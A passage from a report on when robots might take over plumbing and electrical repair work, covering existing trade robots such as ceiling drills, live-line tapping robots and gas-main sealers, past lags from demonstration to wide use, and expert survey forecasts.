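Writers in 2026 give reasons to expect both large and small effects from faster research. Epoch AI identifies transfer to new objects, places and tasks as the main bottleneck. This is mostly a learning problem, so better algorithms would help where robots need it most. On the same theory, Figure has committed $3.5 billion worth of computing power to training Helix, according to 腾讯科技. Holson, by contrast, calls reliability and safety the biggest bottleneck, and those take a long time to establish in the real world. Goldberg and Euchner (2026) stress in *Robotics,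 Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* that robots have very little high-quality data from real physical interaction, which an AI can't produce just by thinking faster.

AI could shorten some of the physical steps in testing. To be 95% confident that a robot floods fewer than one kitchen in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 jobs in a row without a flood. A hundred robots doing six jobs a day on workshop sinks could finish in five days. In customers' homes, with a person watching each robot, the same test would take much longer, and a major change to the robot might mean repeating it. Some faults also take time to appear, such as a joint that starts to leak after six months or a robot hand that wears out after a year. Engineers can speed up wear tests by working the parts harder, but they must still check that the results match ordinary use. Factories add further delay, as Musk expects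 with Tesla's Optimus line.

An invented example shows how much these steps matter. Suppose competitive plumbing robots would take ten more years without AI researchers, with four years of work on computers and six of physical work, one after the other:

| | Physical work at today's speed | Twice as fast | Four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer work 10 times as fast | 6.4 years | 3.4 years | 1.9 years |
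| Computer work 100 times as fast | 6.0 years | 3.0 years | 1.5 years |

Speeding up the work done on computers by 100 times instead of 10 saves less than five months, while doubling the speed of the physical work saves about three years. Someone who expects AI to bring trade robots soon therefore has to explain how it would speed up the physical steps, perhaps by choosing more informative trials, running robots overnight or making simulations accurate enough to replace some tests. Improving simulations will be the hardest of these if Goldberg is right that they are unreliable for hands.

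Faster research should also bring some thresholds forward more than others. A demonstration needs one robot to succeed once, so a better algorithm could bring it forward by years. The date for competitive service should move less, because that would also need thousands of trials, durable hands and a working factory.

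## Machines already doing parts of plumbing, electrical and building work

Some machines already do paid work close to the trades, such as drilling ceilings, mounting solar panels, connecting live power lines and sealing gas pipes from the inside. Nearly all are built for a single task, unlike the general-purpose robots now practicing on towels and USB plugs. But they are good evidence of which parts of the trades machines can take over first, and of how much human help machines still need after years of use.

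### Drilling, marking and lifting

Before anyone can hang pipes and cable trays in a new office building, a worker on a ladder or lift usually has to drill hundreds of anchor holes in the ceiling. Jaibot, a robot from the toolmaker Hilti, can drill these holes. According to Hilti, an engineer uploads a digital plan of the building, and a worker loads the job onto a tablet and positions the robot with a total station, a surveying instrument. The worker steers the robot by remote control, and it then drills all the holes within its reach, according to Construction Digital's *Hilti introduces BIM-enabled construction robot*.

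Rogers-O'Brien's *Hilti Jaibot Pilot Summary* describes the contractor's use of the ceiling-drilling robot in Austin, Texas. One operator used it to drill 355 of the 378 holes on a floor in 12 working hours, or about one every two minutes. The crew also gained about two weeks because the robot didn't need marks on the floor and could start before the floor slab was in. It can't reach ceilings higher than 16.5 feet, and people still have to hang the pipes and cables.

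Other robots draw the floor markings. *Robots are solving construction's challenges, including a workforce shortage* (Cain, 2024) describes one from Rugged Robotics that marks where walls and columns go and even the diameters of water pipes, which workers used to do with a tape measure and chalk line. Dusty Robotics sells a similar machine. Its chief executive, Tessa Lau, says in Autodesk's *Digital Builder Ep 138* that a mechanical crew doubled its productivity, but this is the seller's claim about a single project. Much of the gain came from marking the whole floor before any crew arrived, so nobody had to work around half-built elements.

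Contractors have used Jaibot on "numerous" projects since late 2020, according to the trade magazine Walls & Ceilings. But McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* lists ceiling drilling among the tasks for which robots are not yet used on a large scale. That may be changing, as a report by BuiltWorlds, a construction-technology network, found a surge in use, according to Contractor Magazine's *Contractor Adoption of Jobsite Robotics More Than Doubles in 2026*. A doubling from a low base would still leave most sites without robots.

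Installing panels at solar farms is even more repetitive. Robotics 24/7's *Maximo completes 100-megawatt robotic solar installation* reports that four robots helped crews install 100 megawatts of panels for the power company AES in California. At 600 watts a panel, that is roughly 170,000 panels. Crews working with the robots mounted up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region. This saves labor, but mounting panels is mostly lifting and fastening, and wiring them is a separate job.

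Even at that site, the robots did only about 15% of the project's second phase, according to Oitzman in The Robot Report. The United States added 11,400 megawatts of solar in the second quarter of 2026, according to Norman (2026) in *Safe harbour surge sees US add 11.4GW new solar PV in Q2*, so the four robots' 100 megawatts equals less than 1% of one quarter's installations. Other companies are starting to use such machines. *Spanish IPP deploys automated solar installation platform at 457 MW Texas project* (2026) reports that in November the developer Matrix Renewables was using an automated system from Terabase Energy on part of that project.

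### Connecting a live power line

Robots in China now do some of the work on live 10,000-volt power lines. Grid companies there often keep the lines switched on during work so that customers don't lose power. Line crews traditionally do these jobs by hand from an insulated bucket next to the wires, where a mistake can kill them.

One of the most common live-line jobs is tapping, or connecting a branch wire to a live line. It accounts for about 20% of live-line work on local networks. *Teleoperated Live-Line Distribution Working Robot Based on Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) describes a robot that does this. A bucket truck with an insulated boom lifts the robot to the wires. The robot has two arms and its own 48-volt power supply, so no power cable links it to the ground. A laser scanner maps the poles and wires from a distance, and a two-lens camera locates the wire up close. The operator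 stays on the ground and can set the target by clicking on it with a mouse.

The robot then strips the wire with a three-laser tool, taking about two minutes for a 12-centimeter section. A second tool clamps the branch wire to the bare metal. The operator guides the arms with a handle that pushes back when a tool touches something, providing some of the force feedback a remote plumber would need.

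The researchers think a fully autonomous robot would fail at this job. Wires bend irregularly, their shiny surfaces confuse the depth cameras, and wind can move them by centimeters after the robot has measured where they are. So the robot combines its own plan with the operator's movements:

r = (1 − α)p + αh

Here r is where the arm goes, p is where the robot planned to go, h is where the operator is pointing, and α is the operator's share of control. On a live line, the researchers set α to 0.3. Suppose the wind has moved the wire and the robot's plan is now 2 centimeters too far to the right. If the operator points exactly at the wire, the arm misses by 1.4 centimeters. To hit the wire, the operator has to point about 4.7 centimeters to its left. The method therefore saves effort when the robot's plan is good but adds effort when the plan is bad. The arm also freezes if the operator's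 hand jerks, because a sudden swing could cause a short circuit between two wires.

In laboratory tests, sharing control made the work faster and smoother. But the three operators were all members of the research team, and they steered a small arm past a water bottle and an aluminum post. The team also completed tapping jobs on a live line, which shows that the method can work outdoors but not how often it would succeed.

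People also do much of the other work. In *太高效了！智能机器人8分钟完成电力作业*, Li (2026) reports that workers at a job in Beijing in June handed the branch wire to a robot, which connected it in eight minutes. Two people can assemble that robot on site in five minutes. China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026) describes an operator remotely controlling a robot as it stripped wires and fitted grounding rings. The newspaper reports that the robot took 25 minutes for a set of rings, compared with about 60 by hand.

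The task suits a robot because the same few connections recur throughout a network, and one company owns the wires and chooses the clamps. The robot would also be worth paying for even if it saved no time, because it keeps people away from live wires. A household electrician already gets most of that protection by switching off a breaker.

Yijiahe, one of the main makers of live-line robots, introduced its first in 2019. Its robots completed more than 80,000 tasks in 19 Chinese provinces and municipalities in six years, according to Gasgoo's *YIJIAHE, Huawei Cloud Launch Z200Pro Live-Line Distribution Network Robot* (2026). Crews in Hunan province alone did about 90,000 live-line jobs in 2025 (Hunan Daily, 2026). If the 19 areas averaged even a third as many jobs as Hunan, Yijiahe's robots would have done just over 2% of them in an average year. Their current share is probably higher, since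 sales have grown, and this estimate leaves out robots made by other companies.

The machines are still new to many crews. A grid company in Gannan used one for the first time this year, at an altitude of about 3,000 meters, according to CRI's *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company* (2026). A job in Luoyang in November was still unusual enough to get national news coverage, in Xinhua's *Robot takes on high-voltage maintenance in China's Luoyang* (2026). Yijiahe says its latest model can find connection points, plan its own movements and finish a task in under 30 minutes. If it works as well on poles in the wind as in the company's tests, operators may soon have much less to do.

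### Sealing a gas main from inside

CISBOT, a robot from the New York company ULC, seals the joints in cast-iron gas mains from inside the pipe while the gas is still flowing. Many old cities still have these mains, with a joint about every 12 feet. Workers originally packed the joints with jute, often sealed with lead, and gas leaks out as the packing deteriorates. Crews usually repair the joints by digging up the street at each one.

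The gas company digs one hole, about five feet square, and attaches a fitting to the main. Once the pipe wall has been drilled through, the robot enters through a launch tube, so very little gas escapes. According to ENR, a construction magazine, the robot weighs 85 pounds and is three feet long. It pulls a tether that supplies power, control signals and sealant. When it reaches a joint, its three wheels turn sideways and carry it around the inside of the pipe, and it injects sealant into the jute. A pilot and co-pilot watch through six cameras throughout. ULC's president told ENR that the robot can seal about five joints a day.

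That is slow, especially with two operators, but the president also said the work costs about a quarter as much as sealing joints by hand. Most of the saving must come from digging less. Utility Dive (2024) quoted the company as saying that CISBOT can seal more than 110 joints from one small site. This would take a crew about a month at five joints a day, but sealing them from the street could require digging more than 100 holes. CISBOT therefore pays for itself without replacing much skilled labor. A robot plumber might not bring a similar saving, because a person can already reach the valve under a sink by opening a cabinet door.

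The Construction Index reports that the robots sealed 50,000 joints in their first 14 years, 33,000 of them in Britain. At five joints a day, that is about 10,000 days of work for one robot. ENR counted eight of the robots in operation in about 2018. Their commercial record is long compared with that of humanoid robots. ULC still offers the service, along with cameras that inspect live gas mains, according to SPX's *ULC Technologies*.

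The robots can't travel nearly as far in narrower pipes. The main version works in pipes at least 15 inches across and can travel about 1,500 feet. Slides published by the EPA (2017), the US environmental regulator, describe a version for six-inch pipes that can go 150 feet in each direction and seal 25 joints from one hole. A household's copper supply pipe is well under an inch across and turns sharp corners, so simply making the robot smaller wouldn't be enough.

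### Has a general-purpose robot done a repair for a customer?

None of the general-purpose robots in the experiments, contests and home services described above had repaired a pipe, a circuit or an appliance for a customer by December 2026. The robots in homes tidied and cleaned, and the ones that handled tools did so in laboratories and arenas. A first case may already exist, because a company could have done such a repair with only local publicity or none, but there is no sign of a regular service. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* describes HUMXN's recordings of human technicians. Robot makers would have less use for these recordings if their machines could already do the repairs.

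Humanoid robots are moving toward trade work in new construction and on power grids. Researchers in Japan built one that can install drywall by itself, though McKinsey notes that it has not been widely tested. In July the Chinese humanoid maker UBTech agreed to work with Shenhao Technology to bring humanoids into grid maintenance, according to Gasgoo's *UBTECH Partners with Shenhao Technology, Humanoid Robots Accelerate Entry into Main Front* (2026).

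State Grid, which runs the power network in most of China, has the biggest plan. Li reported in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout* that the company intended to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026. Yang put the cost at about $1 billion in *China plans to invest billions on a robot army*. About 5,000 of the robots would be four-legged inspection robots, 3,000 would be two-armed machines for handling equipment and responding to faults, and 500 would be humanoids for live-line work.

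The report relied on unnamed sources, and a purchase plan doesn't show that the humanoids can do the job. But if State Grid went ahead, humanoids could be doing one kind of electrical work under supervision before any regularly repaired outlets in homes. Someone who had predicted "humanoid electricians by 2027" could then claim to be right, even though nothing had changed for householders.

McKinsey expects slower progress on building sites, where it says large-scale use of humanoids may be a decade away. It thinks they will start with chores such as setting out tools, cleaning, painting walls and unloading trucks. In ten years or more, they might pull wires and install pipes in tight spaces while a person supervises and solves the harder problems. That would count as supervised service in new construction on the report's four thresholds. McKinsey advises construction companies to start preparing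 now. Because it sells such advice, its caution about the date is more persuasive than its enthusiasm about the potential.

### Why repairs in homes come last

Machines have made the most progress in new construction and on utility networks. The tasks they do there differ from a household repair in several ways that affect whether a robot is worth building:

| Task | How often it repeats | What is known beforehand | Main benefit besides saving labor |
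|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling ceilings | Hundreds of holes on a floor | Where every hole goes | Less work on ladders |
| Mounting solar panels | About 170,000 panels at one site | Where every row goes | Less heavy lifting |
| Tapping a live line | About a fifth of live-line work | The type of wire, but not exactly where it hangs | Nobody near 10,000 volts |
| Sealing a gas main | A joint about every 12 feet | The pipe's width and type of joint | Far fewer holes in the street |
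| Replacing a shut-off valve | Once or twice a visit | Often nothing | Very little |

People in the trade make a similar argument. In April 2026, an editor at *Plumbing & Mechanical* wrote that no two service calls are exactly alike, because every building has its own history, and that the judgment they require is hard to automate. Al Schwartz, a retired third-generation master plumber, is less dismissive of robots. In *Are Robots Coming for the Trades?* (2026), he answered "Yes and No" and told plumbers that changes are coming.

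In an earlier column, *Technology and the Trade*, Schwartz wrote that plumbers would be indispensable until a machine could install a plumbing or heating system from the ground up and make it work. This test is demanding, but it covers only new construction.

The table is weaker evidence about general-purpose robots. A machine like CISBOT has to repeat one task thousands of times to pay for itself, whereas a general-purpose robot could replace a valve and then an outlet. If VLAs keep getting better at new tasks, the lack of repetition in household repairs will be less of an obstacle.

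Building sites and utility networks would still have other advantages. They have plans, few bystanders and trained staff who can step in, and one owner can order dozens of robots and arrange the work around them. McKinsey expects humanoids to be especially useful in high-rises and in developments of many similar houses. General-purpose robots will therefore probably start in the same places as the single-task machines, so forecasts for service work should usually have later dates than those for new construction.

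### Prefabrication and easier fittings

Builders can also reduce trade work without sending robots to the site by having a factory make whole sections of a building. In a factory, the workpieces come to the machines, and the lighting and floor stay the same. McKinsey says most automation in construction is already in factories that make parts such as walls, floors and beams. At a Chinese plant that makes steel structures, robots now weld, remove rust and move heavy material while workers supervise and check quality, according to People's Daily Online's *China's robots move from stage to shop floor* (2026).

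The same approach could work for pipes. Explore The Trades' *Automation Doesn't Threaten The Trades*, an essay from a group that promotes trade careers, accepts that machines may learn to prefabricate much of the plumbing and piping in buildings. Its author is wary of predictions after finding a 1955 trade article that predicted nuclear-powered home boilers. But prefabricating pipes doesn't require a breakthrough like that, because ordinary industrial robots can already cut and weld.

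As an invented example, suppose installing the pipes in a group of new buildings takes 100 hours on site. The builder moves 40 of those hours to a factory, where the same work takes 20 hours and robots do half of it. People now work 70 hours in total, 30% fewer than before, and robots work 10. Robots do only an eighth of the remaining work, far below the fourth threshold. A forecaster could therefore be right that robots won't replace plumbers but wrong about how many plumbers builders will need. Cheaper construction might also lead to more building, which could offset the fall in hours.

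Simpler materials have a similar effect. Schwartz (2026) wrote in *Doing the Technology Two-Step* that new materials are making some traditional plumbing skills less relevant and creating a need for others. One such material is PEX, a flexible plastic tubing that a plumber can bend around corners and run in one unbroken length from a central manifold to a faucet, with no soldering and no joints hidden in the wall. Each line can have its own shut-off at the manifold, so someone fixing a leaking faucet wouldn't have to find and force the main valve.

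Power companies have taken redesign further by building the moving parts into the equipment. At a control center in Hunan, staff can operate switches in 500,000-volt substations with a mouse, according to Hunan Daily. Without such equipment, a utility that wanted to keep people away from the switches might need a robot to travel to each substation and work the controls.

Redesign helps much less with repairs in old buildings, because someone has to remove the old parts first. If owners and builders put new plumbing into 2% of homes a year, only about a third of homes would have it after 20 years. The rest would still have corroded nuts and stuck valves. The new fittings would make repairs easier for robots, but also for householders, who might then not need a robot or a plumber.

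## How long earlier robots took to get from demonstration to everyday service

Customers often wait many years after a robot's first convincing demonstration before they can pay for the job it does. Past waits can be used to estimate roughly when repair robots will arrive, without first settling the arguments about touch and training data. The dates to compare for each earlier machine are its first convincing demonstration, first paid use and wide use. Wide use means that ordinary customers in several cities or countries could get it without joining a trial. These dates correspond loosely to the stages of demonstration, supervised service and competitive service.

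### Valves, drywall and plugs in 2015

The DARPA Robotics Challenge came closest to trade work among earlier robot contests. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the finals in California in June 2015. Each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in drywall, cross rubble or rough ground, climb stairs and do a surprise task. The surprise task was to operate a large switch on the first day and to move a plug from one socket to another half a meter away on the second.

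Three of the 23 competing teams completed all eight tasks in their better run. The average score was four, and four teams scored nothing. The winners, from the South Korean university KAIST, took about 44 minutes.

Human operators did much of the work. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes how Momaro, the German robot that came fourth, turned the valve. One operator drove the robot up to the valve, another marked the valve's position on a 3D display, and the robot then made a series of prepared movements. Its hand could turn only 286 degrees, so it had to let go and grip again to complete the circle. Cutting the drywall took more than 12 minutes. The prepared cut missed some of the material, so an operator moved the arm upward and broke the rest out. Moving the plug took almost ten minutes and several tries. Nine people controlled Momaro during different tasks, according to Oitzman.

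The team also tried a job closer to plumbing, connecting two flexible water hoses in its laboratory. Two operators in another room completed 10 of 11 attempts, taking about three minutes on average. The hoses pushed together, so the robot didn't have to tighten a nut.

*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports that most of the humanoids fell in the finals and that no two-legged robot that fell got up again. The top six teams all made serious operator errors as well. KAIST had trouble because a drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practiced with, a far smaller difference than those among old shut-off valves. Other teams found that movements that worked perfectly in their laboratories became erratic on a supposedly identical setup.

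Atkeson and colleagues write that the most autonomy anyone could have expected in 2015 was a robot that could carry out a command such as "Turn valve 204 counterclockwise 360deg." No robot at that year's DARPA Robotics Challenge finals could do that. Vision-language-action models now accept such instructions, though the wording doesn't affect what some of them do.

| Task | Leading teams in 2015, with operators | Nearest result in 2026 |
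|---|---|---|
| Go through a door | About 1 to 9 minutes | Automatic, in tens of seconds |
| Turn a valve | About 40 seconds to 3 minutes | Three of 12 teams finished the fire-station contest, which included shutting three valves, within 30 minutes |
| Move a plug | About 6 to 10 minutes | At most four USB cables in five minutes for an autonomous robot |
| Use a power tool | About 10 to 14 minutes to cut drywall | An autonomous robot won a contest with an electric screwdriver |

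The 2015 times are mostly rough estimates from video, and the later tests differ from the earlier ones, so the table can't give a rate of progress. The door is the fairest comparison because the same laboratory's robots did both the earlier and later tests. That laboratory, the Florida institute IHMC, came second in 2015, when its robot took more than two minutes to get through the door. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes the laboratory's progress over the next decade to a humanoid that goes through doors automatically.

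The 2015 valve was also easy to turn. It had a big round handle, so the robots needed no tool, as *Team NimbRo at MBZIRC 2017* (2018) points out. A harder contest in 2017 required the robot to pick the right wrench and turn a square valve stem. In tests that *Flexible Disaster Response of Tomorrow* (2019) describes, operators had a robot open and close a gate valve and a lever valve, the two types a plumber usually finds on a house's water main, though presumably neither valve had seized. Eleven years after the 2015 finals, there is still no sign of a paid service in which a humanoid turns valves.

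### Driverless taxis

DARPA's earlier contests for cars started just as badly. In 2004, no vehicle got farther than about seven miles along a 150-mile desert route. The next year, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google began testing cars on public roads in 2009, in the project that became Waymo. In 2015, Atkeson and colleagues wrote that "we are now seeing autonomous cars in the real world."

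Holson told Scientific American that he couldn't buy a Waymo ride until 2024, but people in Phoenix could pay for one in late 2018, usually with a safety driver in the car. They could ride without a driver from 2020. The wait from road tests to service was between nine and 15 years, depending on the city and on whether a ride with a safety driver counts.

Waymo has since grown quickly. It gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 American cities in October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It has about 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California, its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Californians drive roughly 80 billion miles a quarter, so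 Waymo's share was about 0.04%. Even where anyone can use the service, it is still very far from replacing most drivers' hours.

Waymo's cars also still need help from remote staff, who stepped in about four times per 100 rides that quarter. Earlier in the year, the company had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Remote help would be harder to give to a plumbing robot. Remote staff can tell a car how to get around an obstacle, but if a robot snaps a valve handle, a person with tools has to be in the house to fix it.

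### Vacuum cleaners, drones and bricks

Robot vacuum cleaners spread faster. Electrolux showed a prototype on British television in 1996 and put a model on sale in 2001. iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002 and had sold a million by late 2004. If a robot vacuum misses a corner or gets stuck under a sofa, nobody is hurt and the owner can run it again.

Small camera drones reached everyday use even faster. In January 2010, the French company Parrot showed one that people could fly with a phone, and it was selling the drone that year. When the United States began requiring owners to register their drones in December 2015, nearly 300,000 people did so in the first month. But a person usually flies the drone by remote control, so its quick adoption is a better guide to supervised service than to robots that work alone.

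Warehouse picking robots quickly found their first customers. In a 2015 Amazon contest, the winning robot took ten of 12 requested items off a shelf in under 20 minutes. Companies were selling picking robots to warehouses by about 2017, and Epoch AI placed the task in its highest category in February 2026. A picking robot can stay in one place, and a worker nearby can deal with an item it drops.

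Bricklaying, the building trade in this group, has been the slowest to bring robots into everyday service. European researchers built robots that could stack masonry blocks in the mid-1990s. An American company began selling a bricklaying robot in about 2015, but a mason still had to work beside it and tidy the joints. Most bricklayers have never worked with a bricklaying robot. Laying bricks is repetitive and the plans give the position of every wall, so it should be easier to automate than repairs. Its slow progress shows that a robot does not necessarily spread through a trade soon after it goes on sale.

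### Ventures that closed

General-purpose robots have had convincing demonstrations before. Willow Garage, a California company founded in 2006, built a wheeled, two-armed robot called PR2 that could open doors and plug itself into wall outlets. In 2010, researchers at Berkeley had a PR2 fold 50 towels. It succeeded with all of them but took about 25 minutes for each. Sixteen years later, Figure's robot folded towels in strangers' homes in about a twentieth of the time, but completed only 62% of its four-towel jobs.

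Willow Garage closed in 2014. Rethink Robotics, which Brooks founded in 2008, sold a two-armed factory robot called Baxter that was cheap and safe to work beside. But Baxter wasn't precise enough for many factory jobs, and the company closed in 2018. Alphabet announced its Everyday Robots project in 2019. The project had more than 100 robots doing chores such as wiping tables in Google's offices, but Alphabet shut the project down in 2023.

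The ventures that closed still contributed to later work. Laboratories and companies still use the robot software that Willow Garage developed, and Google trained a forerunner of today's VLAs on about 130,000 recordings from Everyday Robots' machines. But none of these ventures lasted more than about ten years, less time than Waymo needed to open its service widely. Waymo's owner, Alphabet, could absorb losses, and the division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Hong. Today's humanoid makers have raised far more than Willow Garage or Rethink did, so they can probably survive a longer wait, but a fall in investment could still delay repair robots for reasons unrelated to the technology.

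### Where robots work now

Factories were using about five million industrial robots in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's main association. The IFR has no comparable count of robots working outside factories, but it publishes their sales.

Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, including moving goods in warehouses, and about 130,000 were for all other professional uses. The largest of those other uses was hospitality, where most of the robots guide visitors, provide information or let someone attend remotely. The next largest was cleaning, mainly of floors.

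Building repair is not among these leading uses. Construction robots are increasingly moving from pilot projects into practice, according to idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026), a German press release about the same survey. About 7,000 of the robots sold that year were full-size humanoids for commercial and professional use, but IFR notes that most current uses of humanoids are specialized and that people often have to control them remotely.

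Sales of consumer robots, most of them for domestic use, were much higher, at almost 34.2 million. The robots that have spread most widely outside factories therefore do simple jobs in which a failure does little harm.

The figures come from 238 suppliers, and the IFR doesn't scale them up to the whole industry, so actual sales were probably higher. They also don't show how many robots customers still use.

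### The lags in numbers

| Machine | Convincing demonstration | First paid use | Wide use | Years to paid use | Years to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera drones | 2010 | 2010 | About 2016 | 0 | 6 |
| Robot vacuum cleaners | 1996 | 2001 | 2004 | 5 | 8 |
| Warehouse picking | 2015 | About 2017 | By 2026 | 2 | At most 11 |
| Driverless taxis | 2009 | 2018, with safety drivers | 2024 | 9 | 15 |
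| Chores by general-purpose robots | 2010 | About 2026, with remote operators | Not yet | 16 | More than 16 |
| Bricklaying robots | About 1995 | About 2015 | Not yet | 20 | More than 30 |

The median lag from demonstration is seven years to first paid use and about 13 years to wide use. The median can include the two machines that haven't reached wide use, because their lags will be above it whenever they do. Averaging only the other four would give ten years, which is too optimistic because it counts only the successes.

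With only six cases, the median lag to wide use depends heavily on which machines are included. Removing drones raises it from 13 years to 15, and adding a second machine that spread as fast as drones lowers it to 11. People also tend to remember famous products and failures and forget the many prototypes that never found a customer, so a complete list would probably have more machines that never reached wide use.

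The starting dates are debatable too. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a drive across the United States, while a person worked the pedals. If that was the first convincing demonstration, self-driving cars took 29 years to come into wide use.

### Dates for repair work

For repairs, the lags could start in 2026, when Figure's robots did chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, or with the first real trade job that a robot completes without human control. No robot appears to have done such a job yet, so the table uses 2028 and 2032 as example dates.

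| Starting point | First paid service, median lag | Wide use, median lag | Wide use, from fastest to slowest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home chores in 2026 | 2033 | 2039 | 2032 to after 2056 |
| Trade demonstration in 2028 | 2035 | 2041 | 2034 to after 2058 |
| Trade demonstration in 2032 | 2039 | 2045 | 2038 to after 2062 |

The later starting point is better for most forecasts about plumbing and electrical work. A robot tidying a bedroom shows that part of the repair problem is solvable, just as the 1995 drive showed that part of the driverless taxi problem was. But both demonstrations left out some of the hardest parts, which for repair include corroded nuts, live wires and hidden leaks.

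However, the median for first paid service may be too late, because a company using remote operators could sell repairs before the first demonstration. The 16-year lag for household chores doesn't rule this out, because robots in 2010 were too slow to be worth paying for even with an operator.

None of this shows how long robots take to replace most of the hours people work in a trade. Of the machines in the table, only drones and robot vacuums have sold in the millions, and people with robot vacuums still have to clean the stairs and corners themselves.

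### Whether the old lags still apply

Earlier robots had almost nothing like today's pretrained models. Engineers had to design much of the PR2's towel-folding method specifically for towels, so it was little help with shirts, let alone dishes. A pretrained vision-language-action model needs less work for each new task. Without large-scale training on robot data, Physical Intelligence's model could do none of Holson's tasks. If pretraining removes much of the work between demonstration and product, forecasts based on earlier robots' delays will be too long.

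AI has also recently progressed faster than expected in mathematics and software, and robots did most of Holson's first tasks much sooner than he expected. He told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away, arriving in 2032 at the earliest. He meant home robots in general, and repair robots would probably come later.

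An AI can often check a proof or run a program within seconds, and a failed attempt does no damage, but a repair robot still needs slow tests in real houses. These differences affect how soon each can enter everyday use.

Self-driving cars, which used learned systems long before they were a product, are the main evidence against expecting pretraining to remove the delay. A neural network steered a Carnegie Mellon vehicle in 1989, and Waymo was using neural networks to recognize pedestrians years before it sold rides. Learning helped the cars handle ordinary driving well, but Waymo still needed years to deal with rare events, such as unusual roadworks or a person doing something unexpected. Holson likewise attributes the gap between Waymo's first road tests and his first ride to the time it takes to make a machine reliable.

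How much this applies to repair depends on how much harm the rare failures do. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 80 million miles. To be 95% confident of doing better, a company would have to drive about 240 million miles without one. At the rate Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026, that would take almost two years. A hundred plumbing robots could finish the kitchen-flood test described earlier in about five days on workshop sinks. A plumbing robot can also stop and wait for help, while a car on a freeway may have to react within a second. Based on reliability testing alone, plumbing robots should take less time than self-driving cars to get from demonstration to everyday service.

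Robots would be harder to prove safe at electrical work, because a bad connection can start a fire months after the robot has left. If human electricians' repairs caused one fire in every 100,000 jobs, for example, a company would need about 300,000 fire-free jobs to show that its robot was safer. A hundred robots each doing six jobs a day would take about 500 days to do that many, and the company would then have to wait to see whether any of the connections overheated.

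The physical task is harder for a repair robot than for a self-driving car. A car mostly has to avoid touching anything, while a plumbing robot has to push, twist and cut things that may break. Epoch AI found that robots were much further along in navigation than in handling objects.

Pretraining probably shortens the lags, but nobody has yet shown by how much. If it halved them, a trade demonstration in 2028 would lead to wide use in about 2034 or 2035 instead of 2041. Warehouse robots that learned to grasp went from a contest to paying customers in about two years, which gives some support for a faster start. Even though those robots worked in one spot with a person nearby, they took up to nine more years to reach wide use.

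## Surveys and forecasts that give dates

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published in leading AI venues. One of the many questions was when a machine would be able to wire a house. The combined forecast gave an even chance that this would happen within 17 years, or by about 2040. Dated forecasts about trade work are rare, and most of the others that people cite are about household chores or AI in general.

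### Wiring a new house

The researchers estimated when AI could "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home, without more input from humans." The machine would get a one-sentence description of the job and the same information as a person, such as details of the house. A task counted as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year," whether or not any lab wanted to.

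Of the four thresholds, this is the closest to a demonstration. It could be met before a demonstration, because a lab with the ability might need most of a year to build the machine, or might never build it. The question sets no limit on price or working time. It also covers only new construction, so a robot that passed this test might be unable to diagnose a dead outlet in a 1920s house.

Each respondent answered questions about only four of the 39 tasks, so the wiring date comes from about 250 estimates. Grace and colleagues recruited from six AI venues, none of which specializes in robotics, and 15% of the people they contacted took part. Most respondents probably knew more about neural networks than about robot hands. They also answered before Physical Intelligence was founded and before the experiments in unfamiliar homes.

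### From 250 answers to one date

Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They then averaged the curves, a method that AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also describes:

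F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Here F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the task will be feasible within t years, and n is the number of people. The headline date is when F(t) reaches 50%.

Averaging people's probability curves gives a different date from averaging their 50% dates. Suppose one person's 50% date is five years away and another's is 50 years away, and both think the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year. Their dates average 27.5 years, but the average of their curves reaches 50% after only about 13 years, when the first person is 84% sure and the second 16% sure. Answers of "never" make the combined date later. If a tenth of respondents answered that way, the rest would have to average about 56% before the combined forecast reached 50%.

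The published results include no 10% or 90% dates for wiring, only a chart showing the range from 25% to 75%. How Grace and colleagues asked the question greatly affected the answers. For machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The combined forecast was 24 years. If the same proportions held for wiring, the first group would have put the 50% point at about 2047 and the second at about 2035.

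In the journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write that such large effects suggest even the averages are not an accurate guide. They also note that their respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting.

### Laundry and mathematics

A forecast about a physical task from an earlier round of the survey can now be checked. In 2016, AI researchers expected a robot to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" in about five and a half years, or by early 2022.

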